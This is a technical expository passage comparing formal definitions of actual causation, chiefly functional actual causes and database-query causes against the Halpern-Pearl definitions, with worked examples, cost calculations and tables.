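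Direct sufficiency is also limited when causes form a chain. Suppose $A$ copies $X$, $Y$ copies $A$, and all three are 1. Then $X = 1$ is not directly sufficient for $Y = 1$, because the test also lets us set $A$ to 0 regardless of $X$. Beckers therefore defines strong sufficiency, which links directly sufficient steps into a chain and is stronger than weak sufficiency but weaker than direct sufficiency. FAC has no counterpart yet, though Chuck and colleagues plan to add one. In the examples where they test direct sufficiency, every candidate cause is a direct input to the outcome.

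### The full definition

Given an observed state $s^*$, a context $u$ and a division of the states into regions $\mathcal{I}_1, \dots, \mathcal{I}_K$, the event $X = x$ is a functional actual cause of $Y = y$ if it meets four conditions:

1. *Factual.* $X = x$ and $Y = y$ both happened.
2. *Necessity.* There is an alternative value $x'$ and a witness set $W$ such that $(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow s^*_W]\, Y \neq y$.
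3. *Sufficiency.* The observed state is in the region for $X$, that is, $s^* \in IVP(X;Y)$.
4. *Minimality.* The division into regions minimizes the total cost
$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} |\mathcal{I}_k|\,|b_k|,$$
where $|\mathcal{I}_k|$ is the number of states in region $k$ and $|b_k|$ is the number of variables that the region names.

Chuck and colleagues require the necessity condition to hold in every state of a region, not just the observed one. The minimum in the fourth condition is over divisions that meet this requirement and whose regions are all invariant preimages.

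The total cost can be understood as the sum, over all states, of the number of variables that each state's region names. To keep it low, we put as many states as possible in regions that name few variables. This is how FAC accounts for normality (how usual a state of affairs is), since Chuck and colleagues treat large regions as normal and small ones as rare.

Without the necessity condition, the minimal division would often be absurd. In the whole-number version of the pusher example, the block stays at 500 in about 99.8% of all states. These states all have the same outcome, so together they are an invariant preimage with respect to the empty set of variables. We could put them in the region for neither object, which would add nothing to the quantity we minimize, and the block's staying put would then have no cause. The necessity condition prevents this because an empty set has no variables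 to change.

Necessity can also require a variable that invariance does not. Suppose the pusher is at 3 and the obstacle is at 501. The block stays at 500 wherever the obstacle is, because the pusher is out of reach, so the pusher's position alone satisfies invariance. But moving only the pusher can't change the outcome, since the obstacle would stop the block, and moving only the obstacle can't change it either. The cause therefore has to include both positions.

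With obstacles at 501 counted in this way, naming the pusher alone fails in 1,002 of the 1,002,001 states, or about 0.1% of them.

### A grid with twelve states

Chuck and colleagues also compute the causes for a smaller environment in which we can check everything by hand. A mover can be at position 0, 1, 2 or 3, and an obstacle can be at 0, 1 or 2. The mover advances by one unless the obstacle is in the next cell, in which case it stays where it is. The outcome is the mover's next position:

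| Mover at | Obstacle at 0 | Obstacle at 1 | Obstacle at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | **1** |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The obstacle stops the mover in the two states in bold. In the solution that Chuck and colleagues report, the cause consists of the mover and the obstacle in these two states and of the mover alone in the other ten. The cost is

$$10 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 14,$$

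compared with $12 \times 2 = 24$ if the cause always included both.

The first row shows where the 14 comes from. The mover is at 0 in all three states, but the outcomes are 1, 0 and 1, so these states can't all be in the region for the mover. Removing the middle state adds 1 to the cost, while removing the other two adds 2, so we remove the middle one. The second row works the same way. In the last two rows the obstacle never matters, so all six states can stay.

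Necessity also holds. In each of the ten states, some other mover position would have changed the outcome, and in the two blocked states we can change the outcome by changing the mover and the obstacle together.

The computation also enforced alpha-0-sufficiency, which limits the fraction of settings of the other variables that would change the outcome. Without this limit, a wrong solution would have a lower objective value than the correct one on this grid.

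Under the modified HP definition, the obstacle is a cause in six of the twelve states. Whenever the mover is at 0 or 1, some obstacle position would stop it and another would let it through, so the obstacle passes the but-for test whether or not it blocked the mover. In the FAC solution, the obstacle is part of a cause only in the two states where it blocked the mover.

The two definitions still differ in these two states. The mover and the obstacle are separate causes under Halpern's definition, because each passes the but-for test, but under FAC they are two parts of one cause.

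### Why one total gives a minimal cause in every state

FAC minimizes a single total over all states, but Chuck and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.6 that this also keeps the cause in each particular state free of unnecessary parts. If the division into regions minimizes this total and $X = x$ meets the other three conditions in some state, then no smaller part of $X = x$ meets them in that state.

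The proof considers what would happen if we moved one state. Suppose that $X = x$ is a functional actual cause in state $s^*$, and let $Z$ be a smaller set of variables inside $X$. Take $s^*$ out of the region for $X$ and put it in the region for $Z$, leaving all other states where they are. If the old cost was $\mathcal{L}$, the new cost is

$$\mathcal{L} - |X| + |Z|,$$

which is lower, because $Z$ has fewer variables. Taking a state out of the region for $X$ can't spoil that region. So if the region for $Z$ still satisfies invariance and necessity, the old division wasn't the cheapest one, which contradicts what we assumed. If it doesn't, $Z$ can't be the cause in $s^*$.

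Every state belongs to exactly one region, so once we have a division, only one set of variables can pass the sufficiency condition in a given state. FAC therefore never gives two separate causes of the same outcome in the same state. Minimizing the cost then ensures that this set has no unnecessary members. However, several divisions may tie for the lowest cost, and these may give different causes.

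The theorem doesn't hold in reverse. On the mover grid, suppose we allow only divisions in which the cause is either the mover or both objects. If we put the first row's middle state in the region for the mover and the other two in the region for both, the total is 15. We can't switch either of those two states alone to the mover's region, because it would then share a region with the middle state, which has the same mover position and a different outcome. To get down to 14, we have to switch all three states. Checking one state at a time would therefore miss the better division, in which the cause includes the obstacle only where the obstacle got in the way.

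### Searching through every division

The most direct way to find functional actual causes is to try every division of the states, and this is how Chuck and colleagues got the result for the grid. Their search works as follows:

1. For each state, list the sets of variables that satisfy necessity with at least one witness set.
2. For each collection of states, keep the sets that are on the list for all of its members, and discard any for which the collection isn't an invariant preimage.
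3. Go through every way of dividing the states into collections and giving each collection a different set from those that remain.
4. Compute the cost of each division and return all those that tie for the lowest.

For the mover grid, they report that many divisions are valid but only a tiny fraction have the lowest cost. Once the search has finished, finding a cause only requires looking up which region the observed state is in.

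This search is infeasible for anything much larger because there are too many divisions. If we ignore the validity checks, each of the 12 states can go in any of four regions, which gives $4^{12} = 16{,}777{,}216$ divisions. The whole-number version of the pusher example also has just two variables, but it has 1,002,001 states and therefore $4^{1{,}002{,}001}$ divisions, a number with more than 600,000 digits. In the original example, positions are continuous, so there are infinitely many states and we can't list them. The search also needs the true equations, which a robot learning from experience doesn't have.

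A more efficient search would skip most of these divisions, but Chuck and colleagues note that identifying context-specific independence is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Finding causes under other definitions also takes a lot of computation, and researchers have tried to approximate it. In *Searching for actual causes*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles propose two algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. One is a beam search, which keeps a limited number of promising candidates at each step, and the other uses the structure of the causal model. Users can balance running time against the precision and completeness of the list of causes.

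*Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the definition to avoid much of the search. It tests for a "null actual cause" by comparing the actual event with one designated null state, instead of looking for any alternative that would change the outcome. There is no witness set to choose, and minimality is again the Halpern-Pearl check that no smaller part of the candidate cause passes. If an obstacle's null state is its absence, the obstacle at 20 is not a cause, because the block would still have moved to 52 without it. However, someone has to decide each variable's null state. Chuck and colleagues instead keep the FAC definition and approximate the division by training neural networks to predict which variables matter in each state.

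## Functional causes read from inputs to outcome

Finding functional actual causes requires dividing all the states into regions. The older functional definition, which Meliou and colleagues proposed in 2009, needs only a formula that computes the outcome from the inputs. It applies to answers that a database query returned and to answers it left out. The inputs are usually the rows of the database, each set to 1 if present and 0 if missing, so a missing row can also be a cause.

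A database system can often run the same query through different intermediate steps, and users rarely care which. Under the Halpern-Pearl definitions, however, those steps can affect which events count as causes. Meliou and colleagues therefore allow only input variables as causes and try to summarize everything between the inputs and the outcome in a formula.

In one of their examples, a user's news feed shows all stories from the *New York Times*, but shows a story from a local paper, *IndyStar*, only if the *Times* doesn't cover the same topic. Both papers report on a database conference. Let $N$ and $I$ mean that the *Times* and *IndyStar* have an article on it. The conference appears in the feed if

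$$\Phi = N \vee (\neg N \wedge I).$$

With $N = I = 1$, the conference is in the feed because of the *Times* article. This article fails the but-for test, since without it the feed would have shown the *IndyStar* one. The story of Suzy and Billy has the same structure.

### Potential functions and dissociation expressions

The potential function of a formula is a polynomial that gives the formula's truth value when every input is 0 or 1. It is multilinear, which means that no variable has an exponent above 1. To build it, we take each combination of inputs that makes the formula true, multiply together $x$ for every true input and $1 - x$ for every false one, and add up the products. The formula $X_1 \wedge (X_2 \vee X_3)$ is true for three combinations, so

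$$P = x_1 x_2 x_3 + x_1 x_2 (1 - x_3) + x_1 x_3 (1 - x_2) = x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_3 - x_1 x_2 x_3.$$

If the inputs are independent and each $x$ is the probability that its input is true, then $P$ is the probability that the formula is true. Meliou and colleagues use polynomials because they want to extend the definition to databases with uncertain rows.

$\Delta P(S)$ is the change in $P$ when we flip all the inputs in a set $S$. Suppose all three inputs are 1. Flipping $X_2$ alone leaves $P$ at 1, so $\Delta P(\{X_2\}) = 0$. Flipping both $X_2$ and $X_3$ reduces $P$ to 0, so $\Delta P(\{X_2, X_3\}) = 1$.

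The potential function isn't enough to find the cause in the news example, because it doesn't reflect the priority of the *Times*. A feed that showed both articles would have the formula $N \vee I$, which is true for the same inputs as $\Phi$, so both formulas have the potential function $n + i - ni$.

The dissociation expression preserves this information by splitting variables into copies. It depends on which input we are testing as a cause. When an operator joins several subexpressions and one of them contains the candidate, that subexpression can't share any variable with the others except the candidate itself. For the candidate $I$, the formula $N \vee (\neg N \wedge I)$ breaks this rule, because $N$ appears on its own and again next to $I$. We therefore split $N$:

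$$\Psi = N_1 \vee (\neg N_2 \wedge I), \qquad P_\Psi = n_1 + i - n_1 i - n_2 i + n_1 n_2 i.$$

$N_1$ is the *Times* article's appearance in the feed, and $N_2$ is its effect on the *IndyStar* article. If we flip only $N_1$, we get $P_\Psi = 0 + 1 - 0 - 1 + 0 = 0$. The *Times* article no longer appears, but it still blocks the *IndyStar* one. In the Halpern-Pearl definitions, we get the same effect by holding Billy's miss fixed.

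When $N$ is the candidate, no variable needs to be split, because the candidate itself may appear more than once. Meliou and colleagues prove that every formula has exactly one smallest dissociation expression for each candidate, and their definition uses that expression.

### The definition

An event $X = x$, where $X$ is an input, is a functional cause of an outcome if it meets two conditions:

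1. $X = x$ and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set $S$ of other inputs, called the support, such that
   - (a) flipping $X$ and the whole support changes the outcome: $\Delta P_\Phi(S \cup \{X\}) \neq 0$;
   - (b) flipping any selection $S'$ of the copies of the support's variables, while leaving $X$ alone, does not: $\Delta P_\Psi(S') = 0$.

For the *Times* article, the support is $\{I\}$. Flipping both $N$ and $I$ removes the conference from the feed, but flipping only $I$ does not, so $N = 1$ is a functional cause.

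The *IndyStar* article is not a cause. Flipping $I$ alone changes nothing, so the support would have to be $\{N\}$. Flipping both articles removes the conference from the feed, but flipping only the copy $N_1$ does too, which violates (b).

Condition (b) also matters when there is nothing to split. Suppose a table contains the numbers 20, 30 and 100, and we ask why their sum is at least 30. The 30 is a cause because removing the 100 leaves a sum of 50, and removing the 30 as well lowers it to 20. The 20 is not a cause. Removing it could matter only if the 30 and the 100 were both gone, but removing those two already brings the sum below 30. If we ask why the sum is at least 40, however, the 20 is a cause, with the 100 as its support.

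The same condition rules out the man who loaded a gun that nobody fired as a cause. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman's earlier definition for Boolean circuits lacks the check on parts of the support, and Meliou and colleagues show that he is a cause of the prisoner's death under that definition.

### Shock C

Meliou and colleagues' main evidence against the Halpern-Pearl definition is Shock C, a story the philosopher McDermott published in 1995. A and B each have a switch, and a third person, C, gets a shock if both switches end up in the same position. A doesn't want to shock C, so when he sees B's switch on the left, he moves his to the right. B wants to shock C, so she then moves hers to the right as well. It seems clear that B's move caused the shock and A's didn't, since B would have matched whatever A did.

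With 1 for right and 0 for left, the equations are

$$B = A, \qquad C = (A \wedge B) \vee (\neg A \wedge \neg B),$$

and all three variables are 1. Under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, A's move is a cause. To see this, hold $B$ at 1 and set $A$ to 0. The switches now differ, so there is no shock. If we set $A$ back to 1, the shock returns, whether or not we still hold $B$ fixed.

Restricting the witness set to actual values doesn't avoid this, because the actual value of $B$ is 1. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) points out that the 2005 definition always permits holding variables at their actual values. The 2015 version gives the same verdict on A.

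Under the functional definition, A's move is not a cause. Substituting $B = A$ turns the formula for $C$ into $A \vee \neg A$, which is always true, so the potential function is 1 for every value of $A$. $A$ is the only input, so there is no other input to use as a support. The Halpern-Pearl verdict relies on a combination, A left and B right, that no setting of the input can produce.

But B's move isn't a functional cause either, because $B$ is not an input, so the shock has no cause in this model. Meliou and colleagues accept this because the shock was certain. They then add an input $M$ for B's intention. If $M = 1$, B is mean and copies A, and if $M = 0$, she does the opposite. The shock then occurs exactly when $M = 1$, so B's meanness is a but-for cause. A's move still isn't a functional cause, because flipping $M$ is enough to prevent the shock without changing $A$. Under the 2005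 definition, $A$, $B$ and $M$ are all causes.

This solution depends on what B would have done if she hadn't been mean. Suppose she would have moved her switch to the right regardless of what A did, so that $B = A \vee \neg M$. If we flip both $A$ and $M$, A's switch is on the left and B's is on the right, so there is no shock. If we flip only $M$, both switches are still on the right and C gets the shock. So A's move is now a functional cause, with $M$ as its support.

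B's meanness is no longer a cause. Flipping $M$ alone changes nothing, and using $A$ as the support violates (b), because flipping only the copy of $A$ that acts directly on $C$ prevents the shock. The verdicts on A and B have switched, although the actual events are the same and B still copied A.

Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, argues that A's move also seems to be a cause, but of a different kind from B's. A total cause passes the but-for test, while a path-changing cause may pass only if we hold other facts fixed. B's move is a total cause, and A's is only a path-changing one. To protect C, it is enough to stop B, but stopping A helps only if we also keep B from following him. If Fischer is right, the functional definition leaves out one of two causes here rather than correcting a mistake.

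### Between but-for causes and Halpern-Pearl causes

Theorem 3.1 of the 2009 paper shows that, for input variables, every but-for cause is a functional cause, and every functional cause is a cause under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition.

The first half is easy to prove, because a but-for cause passes with an empty support. To prove the second half, Meliou and colleagues put everything that isn't downstream of the candidate into the witness set, flip the support and let the rest of the witness set follow its equations. Condition (a) then gives necessity. Each way of resetting variables in the 2005 sufficiency check is equivalent to flipping some selection of copies, and by condition (b) no such selection changes the outcome.

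The reverse doesn't hold in either case. In the two-arsonist example, each match is a functional cause with the other as its support, but neither is a but-for cause. A's move in Shock C is a cause under the 2005 definition but not a functional one. The theorem also doesn't extend to Halpern's 2015 version, under which the two matches are a cause only together.

Meliou and colleagues prove that adding intermediate variables or connections to a model, without changing which inputs lead to which outcome, can remove functional causes but never create new ones. Condition (a) stays the same, while new connections can only add copies and therefore selections that have to pass (b). Under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, however, an event in one of their examples becomes a cause when they add a variable that merely repeats the value of another.

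Functional causes still depend on how we write the formula. When both newspapers cover the conference, $N \vee I$ makes both articles causes, $N \vee (\neg N \wedge I)$ makes only the *Times* article a cause, and $(N \wedge \neg I) \vee I$ makes only the *IndyStar* article a cause. All three formulas are true for exactly the same inputs, so we could not choose between them just by changing the inputs and observing the output.

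### Chains and computing time

Functional causation is not transitive in general. In Shock C, A's move is a functional cause of B's move. If we turn $B$ into an input with the value 1, B's move is a functional cause of the shock. But A's move is not a functional cause of the shock.

Meliou and colleagues prove that transitivity holds if every path from the ancestors of the middle variable to its descendants goes through that variable. The Shock C example doesn't meet this condition, because A's switch also affects C directly.

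In a tree-shaped network, where each input has only one path to the outcome, we can test a cause one step at a time. For example, if an "or" step has the value 1, only its inputs with the value 1 are causes. The test takes polynomial time if every step is an "and", "or" or "not", or if the number of inputs to each step is limited.

In general, though, finding functional causes is NP-hard. One example is an outcome $Y = X_0 \vee \psi$, where $X_0 = 1$ and $\psi$ is a complicated formula over other inputs. Here $X_0 = 1$ is a functional cause exactly when some setting of those inputs makes $\psi$ false, and finding such a setting can be hard. Deciding whether a row is a cause of a sum reaching some threshold is NP-complete even for a single table, although one algorithm is fast when the numbers are small.

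Many ordinary queries are easier because their formulas are lists of alternatives without any "not", such as

$$(A \wedge B) \vee (A \wedge B \wedge C) \vee (C \wedge D).$$

The middle alternative is redundant, since it is true only if the first is. After we delete it, the functional causes of a true result are the true inputs in the true alternatives. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are true and $D$ is false, the causes are $A$ and $B$.

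For queries like these, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, use a simpler definition that needs neither a causal network nor copies of variables. A row is a cause of an answer if the query still returns the answer after some set of other rows, called a contingency set, is removed, but no longer returns it once the row is removed too.

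In one example, a user wants to know which genres Tim Burton has worked in, searches a film database for directors named Burton, and is surprised to find "Musical" among the answers. The row for *Sweeney Todd* is a cause because, if we remove the rows for two other directors, David and Humphrey Burton, the answer "Musical" depends on the *Sweeney Todd* row. The rows for all three directors are also causes, and from them the user can see that the query was ambiguous.

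The simpler definition works here because removing rows cannot add an answer to such a query. If the query still returns an answer after the whole contingency set is removed, it also returns that answer when only part of the set is removed, so no condition like (b) is needed. Later work on databases, including *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (2015) and *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond* (2023), also uses contingency sets.

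The news feed is different because removing a *Times* article can bring in an *IndyStar* one. Under the simpler definition, with the *Times* article as the contingency set, the *IndyStar* article would be a cause of the conference appearing in the feed, even though the query had filtered that article out.

### Events inside the network

Because only inputs can be functional causes, Suzy's throw can be a cause of the bottle shattering, but her rock hitting it can't. In a neural network, the same restriction would exclude every hidden unit. Meliou and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that the inputs fully determine an intermediate variable, so the variable itself deserves no credit. The policy it follows might deserve credit, and we can add an input for that policy, as they did for B's meanness.

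Meliou and colleagues also use this method to explain a query's answers by the query's steps. Suppose a customer asks a bookshop's database for all the books in its window display, and *Basilius*, a $20 book, is missing from the results. The query finds these books by filtering first by price and then by a seasonal criterion. The researchers give each filter an input that records whether it would let *Basilius* through. The book passes the first filter and fails the second, so the second is the cause of its absence. If both filters would have rejected it, only the first is a cause, because the book never reaches the second.

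The obvious alternative to a filter is to let the book through, but a person's policy may have several alternatives. As the two versions of B's meanness show, the choice between them can determine who caused the shock. The definition also requires every variable to have exactly two values, so that flipping it has a clear meaning. It doesn't specify what flipping would mean for variables with more values, such as the pusher's position on a line or the brightness of a pixel.

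## How each definition picks a minimal cause

Halpern's 2015 definition and FAC both need a minimality rule because, unlike the database definition of functional cause, they allow causes with several parts.

Suppose that a bank approves a loan if the applicant has an income and at least one of two guarantors:

$$L = I \wedge (G_1 \vee G_2).$$

The applicant has an income and both guarantors, and gets the loan. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the approval has two causes. One is the income, and the other is the two guarantors together, since losing both would have changed the outcome but losing one would not. Subset-minimality requires that no part of a cause meets the definition's other conditions by itself. This rules out "the income and the first guarantor", because the income meets them alone. The pair of guarantors is minimal because neither guarantor meets them alone, even though the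 income is a smaller cause.

### Extending minimality to the witness set

Subset-minimality puts no limit on the witness set. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, propose a stricter rule that covers the cause and the witness set jointly. Their definition applies to single events. The variables in the witness set may take values that never occurred, but only if changing the candidate cause would not affect those variables. (Other conditions concern how a cause's influence reaches the outcome.) For $X = x$ to be a cause of $Y = y$, there must be an alternative value $x'$, a witness set $W$ and values $w'$ such that

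$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w']\, Y \neq y,$$

and no smaller part of $\{X\} \cup W$ can change the outcome. When we test a smaller part, $X$ may only take the value $x'$, but the witness variables may take any values at all.

Lee and Bareinboim illustrate this with an example in which A loaded B's gun, B didn't shoot, and C killed the prisoner. The 2001 Halpern-Pearl definition makes A a cause of the death because it lets us suppose that B shot and C didn't. Subset-minimality can't prevent this, because A's action is a single event with nothing to remove. Joint minimality prevents it because the prisoner can survive only if C doesn't shoot, and since B didn't shoot, changing C's action is enough to save him. Any set that contains both A's action and C's therefore has an unnecessary member.

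The 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition also tests parts of the witness set, but only at the chosen values $w'$. Joint minimality is stricter because it covers every value. For example, Weslake's lamp is on only when at least two of its controls match. Suppose it is on with $A = 1$ and $B = C = -1$. If we set $B$ to 1, $A = 1$ passes the 2005 test. But setting $B$ to 0 turns the lamp off without changing $A$, so $A = 1$ fails Lee and Bareinboim's joint minimality test.

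This strictness has a drawback, which appears in a variant of the two-arsonist example that Lee and Bareinboim don't discuss. Suppose the second arsonist, but not the first, could instead have called the fire department and saved the forest. Only a witness set that contains the second arsonist's action can make the fire depend on the first match. But changing that action to a phone call prevents the fire by itself, so the first match does not count as a cause.

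Halpern's 2015 definition leads to the same odd result. The second match becomes a but-for cause, because a phone call by the second arsonist would have prevented the fire. The pair of matches is then no longer minimal, and the first match isn't part of any cause. Under the 2005 version, the first match is still a cause, because the only alternative value that matters there is "no match". Under the two stricter definitions, whether the first match helped cause the fire depends on an option the second arsonist didn't use.

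Joint minimality doesn't select the smallest cause either. In the loan example, the income passes with an empty witness set. The first guarantor also passes, with the second guarantor's absence as the witness, because removing either guarantor alone would not have stopped the loan. The second guarantor passes in the same way, so all three are separate causes of the approval.

### Redundant causes and responsibility

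The definitions differ most in how many causes they give when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that two or more causes act at once and each is enough to produce it. In a similar case, 11 people all vote yes on a proposal that needs six votes to pass, though here no single vote is enough.

Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, each voter is a cause. If we put five other voters in the witness set and change their votes to no, the result is 6–5, and the proposal passes only if the voter in question votes yes. Each voter is also a cause under joint minimality, because no five of these six voters could have defeated the proposal.

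Under the 2015 definition, we can't imagine that the other five voted no, since they didn't. The only way to change the outcome is to change at least six votes in the candidate cause itself. Every set of six voters is therefore a cause, and the number of such sets is

$$\binom{11}{6} = 462.$$

No single voter is a cause, but each is part of 252 of them.

| Result | Causes, original definition | Causes, 2015 definition | Responsibility of each yes voter |
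|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 6 single voters | 6 single voters | 1 |
| 7–4 | 7 single voters | 21 pairs | 1/2 |
| 11–0 | 11 single voters | 462 sets of six | 1/6 |

The last column uses a measure that Chockler and Halpern introduced, the degree of responsibility. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other variables that we have to change before the outcome depends on the event. The event's degree of responsibility is then

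$$\frac{1}{k + 1}.$$

In the 11–0 vote, five other votes have to change before any one vote decides the outcome, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. The smallest cause under the 2015 definition contains six votes, which also gives 1/6. The 11 voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6 rather than 1.

Responsibility compares causes by size, which the minimality rules don't do. In the loan example, the income has a responsibility of 1 and each guarantor has 1/2. But responsibility doesn't account for how unlikely an alternative is. The engineer who could have crashed the chatbot with one action out of 1,000 is a but-for cause of its output, so the engineer has a responsibility of 1, the same as the user who typed the number.

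FAC handles redundancy differently because it gives only one cause in each state. Chuck and colleagues don't consider voting, but we can apply their conditions to the 11–0 result. Necessity rules out any set of fewer than six voters. All 462 sets of six pass, and they have the same cost, so many divisions of the states tie for the lowest total. In each division, the cause is one set of six, and the other five voters are left out although they voted the same way.

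For the loan, FAC's cost favors the smaller cause. In this state, naming the income has a cost of 1 and naming the two guarantors has a cost of 2, so minimizing the total cost means naming only the income, at least before a repair that Chuck and colleagues add to the definition. The guarantors are then not part of the cause, although they are causes under all the other definitions.

### AND, OR and XOR

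Chuck and colleagues ran their exhaustive search on the three simplest functions of two inputs. XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The search found two optimal solutions for each function. Where the two solutions give different causes, the table lists both, separated by a slash.

| A | B | AND | Cause | OR | Cause | XOR | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A and B together | 0 | A / B | 0 | A / B |
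| 0 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 | B | 1 | B / A |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | B | 1 | A | 1 | B / A |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A / B | 1 | A and B together | 0 | A / B |

Six of these 12 results match those of Halpern's 2015 definition. For example, when both inputs to OR are 1, the two inputs together are a cause under both definitions, but neither input is a cause alone.

The other six results are the cases where changing either input would change the output, such as AND when both inputs are 1. Under the Halpern-Pearl definitions, $A$ and $B$ are separate causes. FAC has one solution with $A$ as the cause and another with $B$. Chuck and colleagues think this ambiguity is inherent in the problem, since earlier definitions can also give several minimal causes of one event.

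But there is a practical difference between having two causes and having two solutions with one cause each. Lee and Bareinboim use the example of a fire that started because someone struck a match in the presence of oxygen. Under their definition and Halpern's, both the match and the oxygen are causes. Someone who uses a single FAC solution would learn about only one of them, and nothing in the cost determines which. (People usually call the match the cause, but that is because oxygen is normally there.)

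XOR also shows a weakness in the idea of a region. In one of the two solutions, $A$ is the cause when the inputs are equal and $B$ is the cause when they differ. Nothing about XOR justifies this, because changing either input always changes the output. Invariance requires that any two states in a region with the same value of $A$ have the same output. The region for $A$ passes only because it leaves out $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. The two states it contains, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, have different values of $A$, so there is nothing to compare.

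### A cheaper but wrong solution

On the mover grid, this freedom produces results that are clearly wrong. The solution that Chuck and colleagues endorse costs 14 and includes the obstacle only in the two states where it blocks the mover. In an appendix, they show what the search returned when they required only weak sufficiency. The table gives the cause in each state, with the two blocked states in bold:

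| Mover at | Obstacle at 0 | Obstacle at 1 | Obstacle at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | obstacle | **mover** | obstacle |
| 1 | mover | obstacle | **obstacle** |
| 2 | mover | mover | mover |
| 3 | mover | mover | mover |

If the mover is at 0 and the obstacle is at 2, the mover advances freely to 1, yet the obstacle is the only cause. If the obstacle is at 1 instead, it blocks the mover, but the mover is the only cause.

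Each state's cause contains one variable, so the total cost is 12. No valid division has a lower cost, because necessity rules out an empty cause. The division also satisfies invariance. The obstacle's region contains one state with the obstacle at 0, one at 1, and two at 2. In both states with the obstacle at 2, the mover ends at 1, in one because it advanced and in the other because the obstacle stopped it there.

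The theorem that FAC's causes have no unnecessary parts still holds here because a one-variable cause can't be any smaller. But the regions are supposed to show where a variable doesn't matter, and we choose them to make the total as low as possible. Grouping unrelated states can lower it just as well as finding a real independence. Chuck and colleagues say this can happen when the outcome has few possible values, in which case FAC might return only part of a cause.

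We can count the solutions by hand, which Chuck and colleagues don't do. When the mover is at 2 or 3, the obstacle can't change the outcome, so the mover must be the cause. In the other six states, invariance leaves eight ways to assign one variable to each state, so eight divisions tie at 12. In exactly one of them, the obstacle is the cause only where it blocked the mover.

Counting a variable as a cause if it is one in any of the tied solutions would avoid an arbitrary choice. This works for AND, where it gives both $A$ and $B$, but on the mover grid it brings back the obstacles that FAC was meant to exclude. The obstacle becomes a cause in all six states with the mover at 0 or 1, the same six as under Halpern's definition.

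The example with 1,001 positions has the same problem. With the pusher at 499 and the obstacle at 200, the intended cause is the pusher alone, which has a cost of 1. The obstacle alone has the same cost, and it satisfies necessity because moving it to 501 would have stopped the block. If no other state in the obstacle's region has the obstacle at 200, we can move this state into that region without breaking invariance or changing the total cost. The four conditions therefore permit a lowest-cost solution in which the distant obstacle is the only cause.

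### Alpha-0-sufficiency

Chuck and colleagues' repair is to replace weak sufficiency with a condition called alpha-0-sufficiency. Let $C$ be the variables that are in neither the cause nor the witness set, and let $\mathcal{R}(C)$ be all their possible settings. The condition limits the fraction of these settings that would change the outcome:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}(C)|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{R}(C)} \mathbb{1}\big[(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x, C \leftarrow c, W \leftarrow s^*_W]\, Y \neq y\big] \leq \alpha_0.$$

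The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for each setting that changes the outcome and 0 otherwise. If $\alpha_0 = 0$, no setting may change the outcome, which is direct sufficiency. If $\alpha_0 = 1 - 1/|\mathcal{R}(C)|$, every setting but one may change it. Since the actual setting never does, the condition is then no stricter than weak sufficiency.

The condition works only if we restrict the witness set. If the set can contain all the other variables, $C$ is empty, so there is nothing left to vary and every candidate passes. For example, the obstacle at 2 would pass as the sole cause of a free move because we could hold the mover at 0. The calculations below therefore use an empty witness set.

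Chuck and colleagues don't report how the mover grid's solution depends on $\alpha_0$, but we can work it out from their definitions. Take the state with the mover at 0 and the obstacle at 2. If the cause is the mover alone, one of the three obstacle positions would have changed the outcome, so $\alpha_0$ must be at least 1/3. If the cause is the obstacle alone, two of the four mover positions would have changed it, so $\alpha_0$ must be at least 1/2. For an obstacle at 0 or 1, three of the four would have. Doing the same for every state gives the following results:

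| $\alpha_0$ | Lowest cost | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 18 | Both objects whenever the mover is at 0 or 1 |
| 1/3 to just under 1/2 | 14 | The one that Chuck and colleagues endorse |
| 1/2 to just under 3/4 | 13 | The obstacle alone when the mover is at 1 and the obstacle at 2 |
| 3/4 and above | 12 | The eight tied solutions |

(In the third row, one other state has both objects as the cause.)

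So the endorsed solution appears only if $\alpha_0$ is between 1/3 and just under 1/2. The published results for AND, OR and XOR need a value of at least 1/2. When both inputs to AND are 1 and the cause is $B$ alone, one of $A$'s two values would change the output, so the fraction is 1/2. If $\alpha_0$ were lower, the cause in that state would be both inputs together, and for XOR it would be both inputs in every state. No single value of $\alpha_0$ therefore gives all the published tables, at least if we test every example with an empty witness set.

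### A rocket and a bird

In another of Chuck and colleagues' examples, a rocket has two thrusters, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and launches if at least one fires. A bird can be at any of 1,001 positions, from 0 to 1,000, and at position 500 it damages the wiring and prevents the launch:

$$Y = (T_1 \vee T_2) \wedge (X \neq 500).$$

In one example, both thrusters fire, the bird is at 200, and the rocket launches. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the bird's position is a cause, because the rocket would have stayed on the ground if the bird had been at 500. Chuck and colleagues say FAC would instead make the two thrusters together a minimal cause.

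Without alpha-0-sufficiency, their conditions give a different result. Turning off one thruster doesn't prevent the launch, so a cause without the bird has to include both thrusters, at a cost of 2. The bird alone passes necessity at a cost of 1. There are 1,000 states with both thrusters on and a harmless bird, and all of them can be in the bird's region because the rocket launches in every one. In these states, the bird is the sole cause of the launch in every lowest-cost solution. The lowest total over all 4,004 states is 4,005, and naming the thrusters instead in these 1,000 states would raise it to 5,005.

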